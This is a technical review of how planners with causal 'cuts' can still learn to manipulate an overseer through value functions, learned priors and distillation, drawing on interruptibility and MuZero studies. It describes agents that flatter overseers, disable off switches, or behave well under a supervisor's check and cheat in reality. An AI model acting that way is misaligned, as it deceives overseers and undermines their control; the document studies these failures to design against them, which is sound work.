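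For events with two possible outcomes, they construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove this is impossible with three or more outcomes, so a town that wanted separate probabilities for no shortage, a partial shortage and a complete one could not rely on such a rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and offers a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

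Scoring rules don't require anyone to hide forecasts, so they lose less data than erasures or holdout groups do. But they encourage honest forecasts without removing the forecasts' influence. For example, a rule that rewards fixed points would lead to a petrol forecast of 0.667, which includes the forecast's full influence on drivers.

They are more useful against a distortion that affects planners directly. Suppose action A always earns 5, while action B earns 0 or 12 with equal chances, an average of 6. A predictor that wrongly estimates B's average at 4 will lead the planner to choose A. Nobody then observes what B would have earned, and the predictor gets a perfect score for A. Engineers who select predictors by accuracy on the actions taken will therefore favour those that lead the planner to choose predictable actions.

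*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proves that competition between predictors can remove this incentive. If each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, it gains nothing by steering the planner towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict, because that helps both equally. In a toy environment, training on this objective improved accuracy and decision quality, and could eliminate manipulation that the predictors had already learned. The method requires at least one extra predictor but doesn't require withholding any answers.

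### Models trained on earlier models' outputs

Generative models can enter the same loop when their outputs become training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a version in which the model's outputs change what people like, people's new preferences determine which outputs they keep, and the next model trains on those. It also reviews earlier work on several models that learn from one another's outputs, where people's choices about what to keep could have a stronger or weaker effect than intended, or the opposite effect.

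Keeping some real data in every round, a common remedy, weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. If half of the petrol network's training data always came from before the first forecast, each retraining would give 0.2 + 0.35p, with a fixed point of about 0.308. The actual chance of a shortage would then be about 0.415. The forecast would match neither this chance nor the chance of a shortage without forecasts.

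To measure the loop's effect, designers need to separate it from the effect of further training. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does this with two lines of language models that start from the same model. In each generation, one line trains on text generated by the line's previous model, and the other trains on fresh real text. Both lines use the same training procedure and amount of data. The equivalent for a planner would be a second network trained on records from places where nobody had used the planner, though there will be fewer such places as its use spreads.

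## Learned value functions

Clean training data would stop the effects of past forecasts from building up in new ones, but the influence of the action now under consideration can still get past the cut. Most searches end before an action's consequences do, and a value function estimates the rest. If the search looks one step ahead, the score is

score(a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the world model predicts after action a, and γ is a discount, at most 1, on later rewards. A value function trained on real records learns

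V(s′) = E[r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … | s′],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that followed s′. This is an average over everything that happened next, including people's reactions and the system's own later choices. The cut alters the world model's predictions, but V was trained on the uncut world.

In the two-report example, report A earns 1 immediately and report B earns 0.8, and the planner has cut the link from the report to the overseer's decision. Its search stops once it has handed in a report, when the predicted situation includes a copy of that report in the overseer's inbox. In the training records, she gave a grant worth 1 in 30% of cases with A in the inbox and 90% of cases with B, so V is 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. With no discount, A scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and B scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. The planner therefore chooses B, with the same scores it would have computed without the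 cut.

The code for the cut is correct but never runs. It puts in the fixed 0.6 when the search reaches the overseer's decision, and this search ends one step earlier. A tree search can also follow one branch further than another, so the cut may apply to only one of the reports:

| | After B, search stops before her decision | After B, search reaches her decision |
|---|---|---|
| After A, search stops before her decision | A 1.3, B 1.7 | A 1.3, B 1.4 |
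| After A, search reaches her decision | A 1.6, B 1.7 | A 1.6, B 1.4 |

The planner chooses report A only if its search reaches her decision in both branches. It could therefore choose A in every test and switch to B in deployment just because it has less time to search.

A longer search doesn't solve the problem if the overseer has more decisions to make. Say she awards a second grant next month with the same probabilities. A search that ends after the first grant scores A at 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 and B at 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.3. Deleting the report from the predicted situation before querying V would also delete its harmless effects, such as using up the office's paper. The network might still use other details, such as how long the report took to write, to infer which report it was.

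The system's own later choices can leak in the same way, as they did when a network predicted the factory's total earnings.

### A critic that scores predicted situations

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this combination of world model and value function in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a small language model proposed four actions, and a world model predicted what the game would print after each. A value function (their "critic") estimated the chance of completing the task from each predicted situation, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate. It completed 66.4% of 274 games, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of the four proposals. When the game's true responses replaced the predictions, it completed 70.4%.

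The critic learned mainly from real results. Each training game ended with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the critic learned to predict this reward from situations during the game. The world model predicts only one step ahead, so longer-range effects "enter only through the critic", as Gao and colleagues note.

Gao and colleagues give an example from ScienceWorld, a harder text game of school science tasks. In one task, the player must focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Focusing on the air doesn't end the game, but the player can't move air into a box. The critics from three training runs estimated the chance of success at 0.03–0.34 after focusing on the air and 0.54–0.80 after going to the hallway. When the researchers played on from these points, none of 24 attempts succeeded after focusing on the air, and 19 of 24 succeeded after going to the hallway.

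The critic had learned about consequences well beyond the world model's single step. If success had depended on an overseer's later decision, the critic could also have learned her reactions, and a cut in the world model would not have removed those reactions from the score. But the tasks involve nobody to persuade, so the experiment provides no evidence about how strongly such a system would manipulate people.

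Gao and colleagues also used the critic's comparisons to train the language model, which then played without the other two networks. Success rose to 87.5% in ALFWorld and 52.9% in ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for ordinary training with a similar amount of play. They describe an earlier web-browsing planner, WMA, whose value model instead learned from how far through a recorded session each step came. That signal still depends on what happened next in real sessions, although it is not a reward.

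### Training rules and interruptions

What a value function learns depends on its training rule. Researchers have studied this closely for interruptions, in which an operator stops a system and makes it do something else. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. On half of its trips outside, it rains and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors.

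*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as part of its task. The robot should learn to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several learners. It points out that a designer can make any policy interruptible. The difficulty is that interruptions may change what the system learns.

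Let Q(s, a) be the learned value of taking action a in situation s. Each of the following rules moves Q(s, a) towards a target made of the immediate reward and a value for what comes next:

- *Q-learning:* r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′), using the best next action.
- *Sarsa:* r + γ Q(s′, a_next), using the next action the system actually took.
- *Safe Sarsa:* r + γ Q(s′, ã), using an action ã drawn from the system's own policy, without interruptions.

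Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa learn to ignore interruptions, while Sarsa does not. In their example, each later reward counts half as much as the one before. One action earns 1 at every step, which is worth 2 in total, and another earns 0.9, which is worth 1.8. The first action leads to a situation where the operator interrupts at least half the time, and the agent earns 0 for each interrupted step. Interruptions reduce the first action's value to less than 1.75, so an agent that counts them takes the second action and never gets interrupted.

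The proofs for these rules assume a finite environment where the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action infinitely often. To allow this exploration, the operator's command must sometimes fail early in training, though the chance that it works can approach 100%. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised planner that uses the first world model consistent with its history. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made to ignore interruptions.

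Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a broader set of cases, where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose, perhaps because of a supervisor or a damaged motor. In their test game, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, a supervisor checks what the agent would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort the task, with a penalty of 3.

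Langlois and Everitt call Sarsa "Empirical Sarsa" when it uses the action carried out, and "Virtual Sarsa" when it draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. They also tested evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward. All 100 training runs of each method gave the same result, and the average rewards below follow from the rules of the game:

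| Training rule | Preferred setting | Action in simulation | Chosen action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor, so she caught them every time they entered the real task. Empirical Sarsa accounted for her when valuing later steps and so avoided the real task, but it did not learn to pass her check. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the two lowest-scoring agents arguably the best, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

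Whether a learned value function ignores interruptions depends on whether its training target includes the change an interruption makes to the action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed Q-learning's indifference to interruptions to its being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. But Virtual Sarsa also ignores interruptions, even though it learns about the policy it is following. The recorded total of later rewards does include the change, as does the target used by Empirical Sarsa. An engineer who repeatedly keeps the value function that earns the most reward in deployment is selecting on total reward, as evolution strategies do.

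Ignoring these changes is not always desirable. In another game, an agent could disable its off switch or leave it alone. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left it alone, although some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between the two late in training. In a third game, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made many of its later movements random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky. Those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it but disabled the off switch in the earlier game.

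A designer can get the right behaviour in both games by choosing which action to record. For an interruption, Q-learning should receive the executed action. For the whisky, it should receive the action the agent chose, so that stumbling looks like an effect of being drunk. This works only if the change from the chosen to the executed action depends solely on the situation and the agent's choice. Kenton and colleagues redrew the causal graph with the chosen and executed actions as separate variables, which shows that the agent cannot see the override before choosing.

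None of these rules stops V from learning the overseer's reactions to the two reports. She reads the report and decides on a grant, which is an ordinary consequence of handing it in, not a change to the system's action. Q-learning would therefore still learn 0.3 and 0.9. Q-learning can make the system ignore interference with its own later actions, but to make it ignore its influence on other people, the designer has to change the consequences used to calculate the values.

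### Values computed in the planning world

One repair is to calculate the values from the same altered model that the planner searches:

V_cut(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P_cut(s′ | s, a) V_cut(s′)].

Here P_cut is the world model with the cut applied. The designer starts with rough values and picks a situation, uses P_cut to predict what follows each action, adds the current values of the predicted situations to the rewards, and trains the network towards the best total. Repeating these steps many times carries information about later rewards back to earlier situations. In the two-report example, the chance of a grant under P_cut is 0.6 whichever report is in the inbox. V_cut is therefore 0.6 in both cases, the scores are 1.6 and 1.4, and the planner chooses A even if the search stops before the overseer's decision.

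The formula assumes that the planner will choose the best action at every later step, as Holtman's agents do. LCDT instead requires averaging over a fixed distribution of later actions. If that distribution gives a 10% chance of running the factory, having a factory is worth 0.5, whereas taking the maximum would make it worth 5.

To produce these values with MuZero, the designer would have to add a cut to its search and also replace the rewards from real play, which its value function learns from, with rewards predicted in the planning world. The rewards from real play would reflect the overseer's real responses.

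The main drawback of this repair is that ordinary experience can no longer correct the values. Holtman illustrates a counterfactual world with a game in which a player adds the numbers on two dice. The average score is 7 in the real game and would be 9.5 if the red die had a 6 on every side, but a network trained on real throws would still learn 7. Similarly, a value of 0.6 after each report would look wrong against the real records, where grants follow the two reports 30% and 90% of the time. Real results could confirm that value only if someone enforced the cut in reality, for example by awarding grants through a lottery with a 60% chance of winning.

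Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this loss could be serious. They repeatedly checked their critic's preferences by playing out two actions from the same situation, and gave little or no weight to kinds of comparison that had not led to better results. In one ScienceWorld run without this check, success rose quickly at first but later grew no faster than with ordinary training. The check would reject a correct preference for report A, because in reality A earns 0.4 less than B on average.

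The planning world also leads the planner to actions that were rare in the old data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained MuZero agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then used the learned models to predict the rewards of different policies. The models were generally too inaccurate for this, and their errors grew as the policies became less like the one that collected the data. A system that usually handed in report B could therefore have a poor model of what happens after it hands in report A.

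Updating the world model can help. In ScienceWorld, Gao and colleagues compared a frozen world model with one that kept learning as the agent's behaviour changed. Late in training, the comparisons with the largest differences in value favoured the better action 53–64% of the time with the frozen model and 88–93% with the updated one. But updating the model on the planner's own results can bring back the feedback described in the previous section. The designer must also recompute the values whenever the cut changes. For example, with LCDT's 90% prior on A, the value after either report would be 0.36 instead of 0.6.

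### Planning without a learned value

A planner can avoid the value function by predicting every step to the end of the task and applying the cut throughout. This takes one extra step for the reports, but in a task with hundreds of steps, the search becomes very large and the prediction errors add up.

The planner can also ignore everything after a short horizon. If it counts only immediate rewards, it prefers report A, which scores 1 against 0.8, but it never builds the factory, which scores −1. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed in an interview with Filan (2025), aims to keep some of the benefits of looking further ahead. It optimises each action only for a person's judgement of whether that action is generally good. A person who expects the factory to be profitable can approve of building it, even though the system does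 not count the later earnings.

This replaces the value function's forecast with a person's, so the system may miss good plans that the person doesn't recognise. If the overseer rated the reports herself and preferred B because it flattered her, her rating could lead the system to choose B again. If LCDT cut the link to her rating, the system would have no reason to prefer either report. A separate rater, or a frozen model of one, could judge the reports without giving the system a reason to influence the overseer.

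The remaining option is a hand-written score for the situation at the end of the search. Robot planners do something similar when they compare the predicted result with a picture of the finished task. This works for a cup on a table because the picture shows whether the robot has succeeded, but a picture of a report in an inbox does not show whether the report is good.

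## Learned action preferences that guide the search

A planner with clean values and a correct cut can still make a choice that depends on a forbidden influence, because it compares only the actions its search examines. In AlphaZero and MuZero, the policy prior largely determines which actions those are. The prior learns from past choices, so it favours whatever people or earlier systems tended to do, including anything they did to influence others.

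### The selection formula

At each point in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result of the passes that have gone through action a in situation s, and P(s, a) is the prior probability of a. N(s, a) is the number of passes through a so far, and N(s) is the number through all the actions available in s. The second term is an exploration bonus. It is larger for actions with a high prior, grows as the search tries other actions, and shrinks each time the search tries a. The constant c sets the size of the bonus relative to Q. MuZero raises c from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 passes, but the examples here keep it at 1.25.

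Suppose there are two actions. The favourite has a prior of 0.98 and a value of 0.5, and the rival has a prior of 0.02. MuZero gives an untried action a value of 0. After n passes that have all gone to the favourite, the formula gives

favourite: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.98 × √n / (1 + n),

rival: 0 + 1.25 × 0.02 × √n.

The rival's figure first overtakes the favourite's when n is about 490. A search with 800 passes, MuZero's setting for board games, would therefore examine the rival, but a search with 50, its setting for Atari, would not. The number of passes needed falls to 10 if the rival's prior is 0.2 and rises to about 41,000 if it is 0.002.

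### A correct score and the wrong report

In the two-report example, the cut gives report A a score of 1.6 and report B 1.4. Dividing by 2.8 puts them on the scale used above, with A at 0.57 and B at 0.5. Suppose the prior learned from an earlier system that had no cut and handed in B 98% of the time because B made the overseer more likely to give a grant.

With 50 passes, the new planner never tries A. With 800, it first tries A after about 493 passes, finds that A is better, and uses the remaining 307 on it. But planners of this kind choose the action with the most passes, so this one still chooses B. A overtakes B only after about 1,125 passes.

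This is a leak, because B's effect on the overseer shaped the old system's habits and the prior carried those habits into the new planner's choice. A prior trained on the behavior of staff who flattered their managers would cause the same kind of leak. Such a leak is harder to notice than one through the value function, because every score the planner computes is correct. If the planner chose the action with the highest average score, it would select A as soon as the search had tried it, but an average over one or two passes can be badly wrong in a larger tree.

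### Search as a compromise with past behaviour

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the selection formula is approximately computing. In regularised policy optimisation, an algorithm looks for a policy with a high expected value but subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They proved that the share of passes each action receives tracks the distribution y that maximises

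Σ_a y(a) Q(s, a) − λ KL(P, y), with λ = c √N / (K + N).

Here N is the number of passes, K is the number of actions, and KL(P, y) measures how far y is from the prior. With two actions, the prior's weight λ is about 0.17 after 50 passes and 0.044 after 800. It shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many passes. For the two reports, the exact solution at 800 passes puts 41% on A, close to the 38% of passes A receives in the search.

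Grill and colleagues also built a version of MuZero that uses the exact solution instead of the pass counts. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, it did much better than the original with 5 passes per move and slightly better with 50. The exact solution reflects a promising discovery immediately, while the counts may need many more passes to do so. The exact solution still includes the penalty for leaving the prior, so it would not close the leak.

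If all the actions have the same value, the best y in the formula is the prior itself, however many passes the search makes. Influence-blind rules produce such ties by design. Suppose report A comes in a plain version and a flattering version that differ only in their effect on the overseer. The cut gives both versions equal scores, so the prior determines the choice. If the prior puts 98% on the flattering version, the planner flatters the overseer even though it has no incentive to do so.

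A hand-written tie-break, such as choosing at random or taking the plainest version, would settle exact ties. Learned predictions rarely tie exactly, so the code would have to treat scores within some margin as equal. If the margin is too small, the prior determines the choice again, and if it is too large, the planner ignores real differences in quality.

### What happens without the prior

Giving every action the same prior would remove the previously learned action preferences from the search. Jinke He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's learned model supports this kind of search. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout.

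The model's errors on unfamiliar policies, described earlier, also appeared for individual action sequences. The researchers sampled situations from each game and tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's reward predictions tended to be less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour grew less varied.

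Models saved early in training also made large errors when predicting the value of the same agent's later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what more search can achieve, because the planner can evaluate a better policy and still reject it if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

He and colleagues then ran the search with the learned prior and with a uniform one, using either the learned model or the true rules of the game.

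| Game | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, far below the true rules | Beat the prior alone, given enough passes |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior alone, given enough passes |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more passes but did not beat the prior alone |

In Cart Pole, the measured prediction errors along the paths the search followed were smaller with the learned prior than with the uniform one. So besides saving time, the prior keeps the search among actions whose effects the model can predict.

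These results may overstate how badly an ordinary MuZero would do without its prior. To isolate the world model, the experiment replaced the value function with random play inside the model, for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander. All three games are also deterministic and fairly small. But one would expect a model that learned from one agent's record to depend on familiar actions.

Keeping the prior therefore preserves a leak, but removing it sends the search to actions where the model is unreliable. The model is likely to be least reliable on the actions that a cut newly favours, such as report A, because they are rare in the old record.

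*Skill-JEPA* (2026) expresses part of this trade-off as a bound. For the candidates a planner samples first, the model's one-step error is at most its error on the training actions plus a penalty for how much the distribution of those candidates differs from that of the training actions. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match, so the guarantee is strongest for a planner that starts by copying the behaviour in the training data. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner refines its candidates.

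### When more search helps

A larger search gives unlikely actions a chance, but it also gives the planner more opportunities to find an action the model overrates. According to *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), if N candidates are about equally good and the model's errors are independent with a typical size of σ, the highest-scoring candidate will look better than it is by up to about σ√(2 ln N). With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.30 for 100 candidates and 0.43 for 10,000. Even 0.30 is four times the difference between the scaled scores of A and B.

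A large search doesn't seem to hurt play in board games. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on five games and added a network that turned its hidden states back into pictures. The pictures became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, and some search paths in Gomoku placed stones on occupied points or continued after the game had ended. More search passes still improved play in Go and Gomoku. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out when the search averaged many values. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of passes.

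Averaging cancels errors only when some are too high and others too low. Guei and colleagues found that averaging over longer paths made no significant difference in Pong, which suggests that the values were consistently too high or too low. A world model with the confounded predictions described earlier would also err in a consistent direction, so extra passes would not remove that leak.

Jia and colleagues diagnose a planner's failures by taking an action sequence known to work and scoring it with the planner's own formula. If it scores better than everything the planner examined, the search missed a good option; otherwise, the model overrated a worse one. In a block-pushing task, the known solution scored better in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. It never scored better in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The formula separated success from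 failure well there when it used real outcomes, but no better than chance when it used the model's predictions.

A search four times larger improved real outcomes only where the planner had been missing good options, and the improvement was clear for only one of the two models. On Metaworld, the best approach was to ignore the model and carry out the average of the 30 most relevant recorded demonstrations. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. For an influence-blind planner, averaging demonstrations would be the worst possible leak, because the demonstrators' habits would determine the action and the cut would never apply.

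A robot planner's starting plan has an effect similar to that of a prior term, though its formula has no such term. In Pandya's block-pushing task, nearly all the plans the planner compared were small random variations on one starting plan. The 78.4% overlap reported earlier came from starting with the imitation network's latest suggestion. When the planner started from its own previous plan, the overlap was 51.1%. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, these figures were 89.9% and 49.4%, so even exact predictions did not make up for a poor set of candidates.

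### Candidates from a language model

A planner cannot list every possible email, report or piece of computer code and give each one a prior, but it can score a few drafts generated by a language model. For example, in Gao and colleagues' household game, the critic could choose only among the four actions that a language model proposed at each step. An option that the language model never proposes has, in effect, a prior of zero, and more passes will not bring it into the search.

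Suppose a firm has sold a customer a faulty heater, and 2% of the model's draft emails to her admit the fault while the rest reassure her. The planner's cut removes any credit for calming her down, so it would rank an honest draft above the others. But the chance that no draft is honest is 67% if the planner samples 20 independent drafts, and still 13% if it samples 100. When none is honest, the planner applies its rule correctly and sends the best of the reassuring emails.

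Asking for different drafts helps if they differ in substance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a variant called Gumbel MuZero that samples actions without replacement, so the same action cannot take more than one place on the list. With two reports and two places, the planner would always examine both reports. But a language model can reword the same reassurance many times, and a program that only checks whether the texts differ would accept every version. The designer could instead require certain types of draft, including one that states every known fault, but would have to foresee which types matter.

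The most relevant experiments involve robots. *PILOT* (2026) takes its first proposal from a network that turns images and instructions into movements. The proposal only sets the centre of the first random draws, so the search can move away from it when the world model predicts a better result. This makes even an unreliable proposer useful. *Back on Track* (2026) also centres its search on an existing policy's action, and reports that this reduces the exploitation of model errors without eliminating it. A robot planner can shift a movement by a centimetre without using the proposer, but a planner for emails would normally use a language model to revise the draft, and the revision would reflect the same learned preferences.

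### Repairs and their costs

*Uniform mixing* replaces part of the learned prior with an equal share for every action:

P_mix(a) = (1 − ε) P(a) + ε / K.

With ε = 0.25 and two reports, A's prior rises from 0.02 to 0.14, and the search first tries A after 18 passes instead of about 490. The benefit shrinks as the number of actions grows. If one of 100 actions had the whole prior, each of the others would get 0.0025, and the search would need about 26,000 passes to reach any of them.

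MuZero already does something similar in training. As Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, developers usually add noise to the prior during training to encourage exploration. He and colleagues used noise for a quarter of the prior at the root of the tree in their Cart Pole and Lunar Lander agents, but left it out when they wanted the agents to play their best moves. A designer who wants protection in deployment therefore has to keep some mixing there too, and accept weaker predictions as a result.

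Another repair is to train a new prior only on influence-blind choices. The designer would run a slow search with the cut in place and a uniform prior, then train the new prior on the results. This keeps the old habits out of the training data, but it starts with the kind of search that failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The designer would also have to repeat the work whenever the cut changed.

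Starting from the old prior and letting the cut search correct it is easier, but unreliable. In the two-report example, A gets 38% of the passes in an 800-pass search, and a prior trained on that result would put A well ahead in the next round, at about 71%. In a 50-pass search, A gets none, so training lowers its prior further. The plain and flattering versions have tied scores, so each round largely reproduces the preference it started with.

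A designer might also limit how far the planner relies on uncertain predictions. The planner could query several separately trained world models, measure their disagreement u(a), and subtract a multiple of it from each score:

score(a) − β u(a).

Penalizing disagreement between models makes the planner less likely to choose an action merely because one model overrates it. But models usually disagree most about actions that are rare in the data. If the penalty is 0.1 for A and zero for B, A's scaled score falls from 0.57 to 0.47, below B's 0.5, and the planner again chooses B, the action the old system preferred.

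*Second Thoughts* (2026) describes a related check. Before accepting a plan from its search, the planner compares it with repeated imagined runs of its usual policy. The runs show how much results vary within one model, but they cannot reveal a mistake that appears in every run. The comparison again favors the usual policy when the result is unclear.

The dilemma eases if the model becomes more accurate about unusual actions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes giving each training example a weight of

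ν(a | x) / π_b(a | x),

where x is the situation, π_b is the behaviour policy and ν is a policy that picks every action equally often. An example of report A would then count 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 times, and an example of B about half a time. This makes the network pay more attention to A, but if there are only 20 examples of A among 1,000 reports, there are still only 20 afterwards. The same work describes continuing the training with ν set to the planner's own distribution of actions, and collecting new data by carrying out selected actions.

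*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) similarly retrains the model on corrected versions of the trajectories its planner produces. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but with a real overseer, somebody has to hand in more copies of report A and record what she does. This exposes the training data to the feedback described earlier.

Jia and colleagues' test could help a designer decide which repair to try. A person writes the honest email about the heater, and the planner scores it with the cut in place. If it scores higher than every draft the planner considered, the problem is in the proposer, and mixing or a wider range of drafts should help. If it doesn't, the problem is in either the world model or the choice rule, and a longer list would only give the planner more reassuring emails.

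## Training a network to replace the planner

A policy prior guides the search, but the planner still makes the choice. Once the prior is good enough, a developer may wonder whether the search is worth keeping. Distillation removes the search by training a network, here called the *student*, to output the planner's choices directly. The planner and its cut are then used only to produce the student's training data.

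### What a search costs

A planner needs hundreds or thousands of predictions for every decision, whereas a student runs once per decision and the developer trains it only once.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search computation can be replaced by training computation. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He then tested saved versions of the networks on a 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search computation at the same playing strength, until the tree had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, because search has to improve play in only one position while training has to improve it in all of them.

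Jones's figures show why the number of decisions matters. Let T be the cost of the original training, c the cost of one search and N the number of decisions. The lightly trained system costs T + cN, and the heavily trained one costs 10T + cN/15. The two are equal when

N = 9T / (14c/15) ≈ 9.6 T/c.

If the original training used as much compute as a million searches, the extra training would save more compute than it used after about 9.6 million decisions. One household robot might take years to make that many, but a recommender with ten million readers would make them in a day. Jones's exchange rate between training and search probably won't hold exactly outside a small board game. Still, the systems that influence the most people also have the most compute to save by dropping the search.

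### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described *expert iteration*, a way to build the student and improve the planner together. The expert is a tree search and the apprentice is the student network. As in AlphaZero's training loop, the student learns from the results of the search and then guides the next search. Unlike in AlphaZero, the student plays the training games alone, and the search only works out what to play in the positions that come up.

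Anthony and colleagues tested this on 9×9 Hex, starting with imitation alone. Their search ran 10,000 simulated games before each move, and the students learned from 100,000 of its decisions. They trained some students on the move the search chose and others on the share of simulations it gave each move. Both kinds predicted the search's move about equally well, but the second kind played better by about 50 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. Training on shares penalises a mistake less when the search spread its simulations over several moves, so the student can concentrate on the decisions that matter.

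The search then labelled another 300,000 positions from the student's own play. This added 120 points and brought the student level with the search. Without searching, the student won 87 of 162 games against it.

Putting the student back into the search helped far more. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one, although running the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

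### How much the search still adds

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distil a much stronger planner. They took 10 million human chess games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of the 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and chooses the best, without looking further ahead.

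The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But its rating against other programs was 2299, while the version of Stockfish used to train it scored 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do, and that people often resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them. Ratings against people and against programs may also not be comparable.

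*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to a language model trained on game records. In *external* planning, an ordinary program runs a tree search and queries the model for the legal moves, the next position and the value of each move. In *internal* planning, the model writes out a search tree as text, followed by its final move. It learned this from example trees in text whose positions Stockfish had scored.

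External planning improved the model's chess steadily, from 2923 points without search to 3209 with 2,000 passes. These ratings overstate the strength of the searching versions, which are too slow for the fast games that define the scale. Internal planning also improved with larger trees, and the model generated a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

| Chess system | Without search | With search |
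|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network | 1992 | 2470 (400 passes) |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | 2418 | 2858 (400 passes) |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and its Stockfish teacher | 2299 | 2711 (50 ms per move) |
| Schultz and colleagues' model, external planning | 2923 | 3209 (2,000 passes) |

The last row uses a different rating scale from the others. In every row, search adds hundreds of rating points. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network designed to play well instead of to copy an engine. According to Ruoss and colleagues, such networks outplay theirs at a similar size while using less computation, so the gap may narrow even if distillation doesn't improve.

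Chess may be unusual. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the full system 100%, a version that searched during training but not afterwards scored a median of 90.3%. A version that never looked more than one step ahead scored 46.7%. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from using it during training. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright, benefited strongly from search during play.

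In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, He and colleagues found a larger benefit from planning. Full MuZero did substantially better than its policy prior alone throughout training. In the household games of Gao and colleagues (2026), however, the language model they trained on their critic's comparisons did better alone than their planner had. Developers who see results like that will be tempted to deploy the trained network without the planner.

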